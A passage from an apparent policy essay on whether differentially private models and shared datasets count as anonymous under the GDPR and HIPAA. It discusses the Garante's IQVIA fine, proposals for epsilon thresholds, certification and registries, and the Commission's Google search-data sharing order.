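Current guidance does not go as far as this proposal. Brännvall and colleagues discuss two NIST publications on testing. One calls for agencies to document that they validated their tests for the purpose, but neither explains how to do so. Findata, the Finnish authority for the secondary use of health data, sends applicants a questionnaire before a model may leave its secure environment, and one of its many questions is about attack testing.

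Validation is worth doing, if only because it would make it harder to pass off a weak test as strong evidence. But the group would still not know how many exposed patients are too many, which Brännvall and colleagues regard as a legal question. A method validated against today's attacks also cannot show how a model will resist an attack that someone invents after the vendor has the weights.

### The IQVIA decision

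IQVIA Solutions Italy, part of an international health data company, held a database on about a million patients of 800 general practitioners and used it for studies, some of them for drug companies. IQVIA called the data anonymous. In a decision of 23 September 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, disagreed and fined IQVIA €7 million, according to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026).

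Each patient in the database had a fixed code that linked years of diagnoses, prescriptions and examinations with the patient's sex, year of birth and location. The Garante found that this made it possible to single patients out, so the data was personal and the whole GDPR applied. It also found that IQVIA had no appropriate legal basis, had not informed patients adequately, and had failed to set retention periods, carry out an impact assessment or secure the data properly.

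*Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that IQVIA had evidence for its claim from two assessments, which it had commissioned from a company in its own group. Both rated the risk of re-identification as low, and one used k-anonymity and arrived at a risk value of 3. The Garante replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave people open to singling out. It also treated IQVIA's commissioning of the assessments as a sign that IQVIA was in charge of the processing.

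*Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) describes an add-on, installed on IQVIA's commission, that copied records from doctors' practice software. Doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields. The add-on did not remove them, and nobody had properly checked its output. As a result, the database directly identified about 3,370 patients and held health information on about 3,080 of them. These patients made up only about 0.3% of the total, so someone who read the records of 200 randomly chosen patients would have missed all of them about half the time. Searching the free text for tax codes would have been a much better test.

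IQVIA also relied on the Court of Justice's ruling in EDPS v SRB, under which coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify anyone. According to Hennis, the Garante answered that IQVIA was a controller, not just a recipient, from the moment the data left the doctors' practices, because it had chosen the add-on, paid the software company and owned the database. A vendor that installs its own extraction tool at the hospital group's sites could be treated the same way, even if it sees only coded records.

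The case did not involve differential privacy, and adding noise to IQVIA's results would not have changed the Garante's main findings. Rijo reports that IQVIA already delivered its studies to drug companies as aggregated reports. The Garante objected to the database behind those reports.

The Garante gave IQVIA 120 days either to make the processing comply with the GDPR, if it wants to continue, or to have the doctors anonymise the records themselves under safeguards the authority specified. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, so a court may still review the Garante's reasoning.

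## Proposals for aligning the legal and technical standards

The hospital group can prove that its model satisfies a given epsilon, but nobody can tell it which epsilon would make the weights anonymous under the GDPR or de-identified under HIPAA. Lawyers, computer scientists and officials have proposed several ways to link the legal standards to the technical one.

| Proposal | What it would change | Who would decide | What could go wrong |
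|---|---|---|---|
| Joint legal and mathematical definitions | Terms such as "singling out" would have a testable meaning | Regulators with expert help, and finally the courts | Vendors present a minimum requirement as proof of anonymity |
| A threshold for epsilon | Outputs below a set value would count as anonymous or de-identified | The EDPB or HHS | Developers pick a unit and a delta that fit the number |
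| Certification and codes of conduct | Outsiders would check tools and practices in advance | Accredited bodies, industry associations and data protection authorities | A certified tool leaks |
| Public registries of epsilons | Anyone could see what others have deployed | Whoever runs the registry | Common values come to seem safe |
| EU implementing acts | Technical criteria would have legal force | The European Commission, with the member states | The Commission weighs privacy against its other aims |

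### Definitions written jointly

Nissim's "legal theorems", such as the proof that differential privacy prevents predicate singling out, come from a method that could work for other legal terms. Lawyers use the statute and regulators' guidance to work out the minimum a term must mean. Mathematicians turn that minimum into a formal definition and prove whether a technique satisfies it. In 2018 Nissim and a group of lawyers and computer scientists applied the method to FERPA, the US law on student records. Where the statute was ambiguous, they chose a stricter reading so that their result for differential privacy would still hold if a court preferred a looser one.

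Altman and colleagues argue that legal and technical experts must design such concepts together from an early stage, rather than only review each other's finished work. They compare current regulation to patching software after each break-in, which can leave people exposed for long periods between patches.

The proposal for the GDPR would roughly require any tool claiming to anonymise arbitrary personal data to prevent predicate singling out, judged against what an attacker could achieve by guessing. The EDPB could still add this requirement to its anonymisation guidelines. Vendors of k-anonymity software would then have to show that their version resists the known attacks.

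The sentence would help the hospital group less. The theorem holds for any fixed epsilon as the dataset grows, so it doesn't show whether an epsilon of 0.5 or 5 is small enough for 200,000 patients. Because the requirement is only a minimum, the EDPB would also have to say clearly that a tool can meet it and still fail to anonymise.

### A number for epsilon

An official threshold for epsilon would help small hospitals, which can't easily pay an expert to assess every release. It could also make national authorities more consistent, since two of them can now reach different conclusions about the same model. Without an official number, developers set their own, and many accept any epsilon below 10. Health regulators already use fixed numbers in other rules. HIPAA's Safe Harbor allows a three-digit ZIP code only if the area has more than 20,000 people. Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon point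 out in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics* that the European Medicines Agency uses a re-identification risk threshold of 0.09, which amounts to hiding each patient among 11.

It is hard to turn such a figure into an epsilon. Suppose a regulator borrowed the agency's 9% and required that no recipient become more than 9% sure that a given person was in the training data. With a negligible delta, the largest epsilon per person would depend on how sure the recipient was to begin with:

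| Recipient's belief before seeing the model | Largest epsilon that keeps it below 9% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 0.6 |
| 9% or more | none |

A regulator who set the threshold at 4.6 would protect people from strangers but not from their neighbours. A threshold of 0.6 would make many models that only strangers will ever see less accurate than they need to be. Lison and colleagues therefore want thresholds calibrated to the data and its use.

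The unit of privacy is a bigger problem. If a rule required only an epsilon of at most 2, the hospital group's per-admission guarantee would pass and the Google keyboard model's per-device guarantee would fail, even though the per-device guarantee covers far more of each person's data.

A regulator could avoid the worst of these problems by attaching conditions to the epsilon threshold. Epsilon would have to cover all of a person's data across every release from the same dataset, delta would have a fixed maximum, and the developer would have to provide evidence that the program matches the proof. A model that met these conditions would be presumed anonymous for specified kinds of recipient, and a developer with a larger epsilon could still argue that its model was anonymous. The EDPB could put such a presumption in its guidelines, though courts could depart from it. HHS could describe one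 in guidance for experts, but to let hospitals rely on it without an expert, it would have to amend section 164.514(b), which recognises only two routes to de-identification.

A presumption would still give developers a reason to stop at the threshold when they could do better. It would also add to the pressure to collect more records.

### Certificates and codes of conduct

Article 42 of the GDPR already lets accredited bodies or data protection authorities certify processing operations for up to three years, though a certificate doesn't reduce the controller's responsibility. Article 40 lets an industry association draft a code of conduct and submit it to an authority for approval. HHS doesn't recognise private certificates of HIPAA compliance.

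Cohen and Nissim broke a tool that the French authority had certified as providing "GDPR-level anonymity", which shows the risk of certifying anonymity itself. According to Altman and colleagues, the vendor advertised the tool as an off-the-shelf solution that complied with the GDPR. A hospital that bought it would have had good reason to rely on the certificate, and withdrawing the certificate would not take back answers people had already received from the tool.

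A certificate would be more reliable if it covered only how the training program works, which doesn't depend on the buyer's patients or on who will receive the model. An accredited body could check that a given version of the program samples records at random, clips each person's contribution and reports the right epsilon. It could also run planted-record audits with validated tests. The certificate should leave the controller to decide whether the resulting weights are anonymous, because that depends on the patients and the recipients.

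Codes of conduct are well suited to decisions that can't be automated. A hospital association could commit its members to using the patient as the unit of privacy, counting all releases against one privacy budget, and telling vendors what the guarantee doesn't cover. Because the association would be writing rules for its own members, the approving authority would need enough technical knowledge to recognize a weak code.

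### Registries of deployed epsilons

In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people who had deployed differential privacy and found no consensus on how to choose epsilon. They proposed a public Epsilon Registry, where organisations would record their parameters and the reasons for them. This is the easiest proposal to adopt, since it needs no new law. It could still have some legal effect, because Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR refer to the state of the art. If the registry showed that five hospitals had trained useful models at an epsilon of 1 per patient, a regulator could more easily question a sixth that used 8.

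A registry could also be used to justify a high epsilon. If most entries were around 8, a developer could cite them as normal practice, although the number of organisations that use a value has no effect on what an attacker can learn. A voluntary registry would attract the organisations with the best figures. For the registry to be useful, its operator would have to require each entry to state the unit of privacy, the releases covered and the intended recipients as well as epsilon.

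### Criteria set by implementing act

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed adding Article 41a to the GDPR. The article would let the Commission adopt implementing acts, which are binding measures, to set criteria for when pseudonymised data no longer counts as personal data for certain recipients. A controller could then cite its compliance with those criteria as evidence that nobody could re-identify the people concerned.

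The EDPB and the EDPS criticised the Omnibus's approach to personal data in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, which the National Law Review describes in *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). Lison and colleagues object to the Commission's role on constitutional grounds, because Article 8(3) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the supervision of data protection to independent authorities, and the Commission isn't one.

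The proposal is still being negotiated and is not law. Even if adopted as the Commission proposed it, Article 41a might not help the hospital group, because it concerns pseudonymised data, and model weights contain no coded records.

### The rules for Google's search data

The Commission has already used an implementing act to set anonymisation criteria under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on dominant online platforms. Article 6(11) requires Google to share data on searches, clicks and rankings with rival search engines and to anonymise any personal data in it.

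Google began offering a dataset of search queries in March 2024. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text within 13 months. This removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries; *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data* (Francis and Dewes, 2026) puts the loss at more than 99%. Rivals most need rare queries, because they see too few of them to learn from. Only one company took a licence, and it acquired a small sample.

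The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026, published draft measures on 16 April and adopted its decision on 16 July. It applied the threshold to the parts of each query instead of the whole. Software splits a query into names, addresses, numbers and single words, and Google may share the query only if more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each part. The July decision also requires Google to:

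- remove user identifiers, exact times and the addresses of advertisers' pages
- drop queries longer than 95% of those in the same language
- release queries separately, except for chains of up to three in which a user refined a search
- replace exact viewing times with broad intervals
- wait at least seven days before sharing a query

The word threshold removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries. The Commission tightened the rules on location and device after the consultation, as PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* sets out:

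| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A map cell of at least 3 km² with at least 1,000 users | A region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| Users who must share the same language, location and device type | 50 | 1,000 |

If fewer than 1,000 users match, Google gives only the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

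The Commission doesn't expect these steps to be enough on their own, so recipients also have to keep the data in a separate environment, delete it after 13 months and never try to identify anyone. They may use it only to improve their search services, which rules out advertising and the training of general-purpose AI models. An independent auditor must approve each recipient's safeguards before the recipient gets any data, again within six months and then every year.

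### Why the Commission did not use differential privacy

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer and former head of Google's anonymisation consulting team, was a paid adviser to the Commission. In his blog post *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, he explains that the Commission's team didn't try to provide guarantees against every possible attacker, as differential privacy does, because that would be "largely incompatible with achieving reasonable utility for this use case".

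The definition of differential privacy supports his claim. If only one person typed a query, a program that publishes only queries from the data can't output it when her data is missing, so Pr(A(D′) ∈ S) is zero. When her data is present, the probability of publishing the query is then at most e^ε × 0 + δ, which is δ. A differentially private release would therefore leave out practically every query that a single user typed. PPC Land reports from the decision that such queries make up between 80% and 90% of the distinct queries Google receives over 13 months.

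Many queries that are not so rare would disappear too. A program could count how many people typed each query, add Gaussian noise and publish the queries whose noisy count passed a threshold. With an epsilon of 1, a delta of 10^-7 and at most 100 different queries from each person, the threshold would have to be about 300 people. Google's threshold of 30 had already made the data almost useless to rivals.

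Daily sharing makes the privacy budget even harder to limit. A recipient can receive data for up to five years, and if the daily epsilons are simply added, even 0.01 a day comes to about 18.

Differential privacy could still have protected part of the data, such as click statistics for popular pages, but rivals have little need for those. A language model trained with differential privacy could generate realistic rare queries. Rivals could use these to get better at interpreting odd phrasing, but they wouldn't learn which real pages people had found useful.

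Google didn't propose differential privacy either, though the scientist who presented its privacy case to the Commission specializes in it. In May, Google offered to replace each rare query with the most similar common one. In PPC Land's example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" would become "dundrum to red cow", which no longer shows that the user wanted a bus.

The Commission also had less freedom than a hospital to give up usefulness for privacy. Its draft guidelines with the EDPB on how the DMA and the GDPR interact say that, among methods that anonymise search data, a company should choose the one that keeps the data most useful. The hospital group has no duty to make its weights useful to a vendor, so it can accept a larger loss of accuracy.

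### What the EDPB asked for

On 5 May the EDPB sent comments on the April draft, with a covering letter from its chair, Anu Talus (2026). The board accepts that contracts can help to make search data anonymous, but only for the risk that remains after robust technical measures. It counts the contracts here because an implementing act obliges Google to impose them. It warns that the measures might not be sufficient under the GDPR in other cases, and that its comments are not a general endorsement.

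Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the EDPB also called the click data "highly unique" and suggested adding noise to it. The final order includes the EDPB's requests to delete exact times and limit device types to three, but published accounts of the decision don't mention added noise. Noise alone wouldn't have made the data differentially private, since that also requires a limit on each user's total contribution and a privacy budget.

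Rijo quotes Peter Craddock, a Brussels lawyer who thinks the letter conflicts with the stricter draft guidelines on anonymisation that the EDPB published in July. The letter and the guidelines are closer on contracts than he suggests, because both allow contracts to supplement technical measures but not replace them. They differ more on whose data needs protection. The search order requires Google to anonymise only the data of the person who typed the query. If Alice searches for Bob, Google has to hide Alice's identity but can leave Bob's name in the data. The GDPR therefore still applies to the shared dataset, and each recipient is a controller for Bob's data.

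The hospital group can't copy this arrangement for its weights. No implementing act requires its vendor to accept audits, and a patient's notes can name a relative whom the group must also protect.

### The dispute over the remaining risk

Desfontaines and the Commission treat the risk left by the technical measures as acceptable unless one of three attacks works: finding a chosen person's searches, identifying the author of a randomly chosen search, or identifying large numbers of users by fairly simple means. An attack counts only if the attacker is highly certain of the result, and the first two must also have a significant chance of success. The technical measures can pass this test even if they leave a few users exposed, but the contracts must then protect those users. The EDPB's July draft instead requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for every individual.

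Google tested the April measures and looked for the worst cases. Sergei Vassilvitskii, its differential privacy specialist, told Reuters that Google's testers had re-identified users in under two hours, according to The Next Web (2026). The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers over at least two months, had chosen its examples carefully and had ignored the contracts.

The Commission's experts tried to work out which separate queries came from the same user. For moderately similar queries in a group of 1,000, they were right as little as 10% of the time, and for unrelated queries they did little better than chance. But Google found that their report gave a success rate of 20% for very similar queries in a group of 5,000, when the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error that didn't affect its findings.

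These results are compatible. Google showed that some people were exposed under the April draft, and the Commission showed that the attacks it tried would not expose most people. Neither result gives an upper limit on what a better attack could achieve, which a differential privacy guarantee would have provided.

Lison and colleagues criticised the April draft for checking each part of a query separately. The query "Divorce lawyer for dentist with twins in Leuven" consists of common words, but perhaps only one person has ever typed it. The July decision doesn't resolve this problem, because the minimum of 1,000 users applies to language, location and device, not the text. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* fairly replies that a unique record doesn't necessarily reveal who wrote it. In this example, though, anyone who knows a dentist in Leuven with twins could make a good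 guess.

Lison and colleagues also found no justification for the threshold of 50. They preferred Google's rule of 30 in one respect, because an auditor can easily check it. The Commission's method depends on software that recognises names and addresses. Google chooses that software but must tell the Commission what it plans to use.

In late September 2026, Google challenged the order at the EU's General Court (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026) and, according to The News International (2026), asked the court to suspend it while the case is pending. Unless the court does so, rivals could start receiving data in early 2027. The Commission must review the measures every two years and can reopen the case sooner if new tests show that the measures don't work.

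### Purpose, fairness and power

All five proposals concern what an output reveals, and a critic such as Mühlhoff would object that this leaves out most of what people fear. The search data case supports the objection. Google's threshold of 30 protected users well, but it also kept rivals from competing, so the strict privacy standard benefited Google. The Commission's thresholds also have uneven effects. If fewer than 1,000 people in a country search in a minority language on a tablet on a given day, Google deletes their records, and rivals learn less about how to serve them.

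The usual reply is that it would be unreasonable to reject a good measure of one risk because it doesn't measure the others. If regulators agreed on an epsilon per patient for a given kind of recipient, the hospital group would know whether its model reveals too much about the people it was trained on. Regulators could then spend more time on how the vendor uses the model and whether it works equally well for all patients, which no single number could show.

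But under the GDPR, purpose limitation stops applying to a model's weights once they are anonymous, so a decision about what the model reveals also removes a limit on how people may use it. The search order avoids this problem by limiting the purposes for which recipients may use the data, even though the Commission considers the searchers anonymous. Lawmakers could do the same for models trained on patient records by accepting a small epsilon as proof of anonymity while still limiting how anyone may use the weights.
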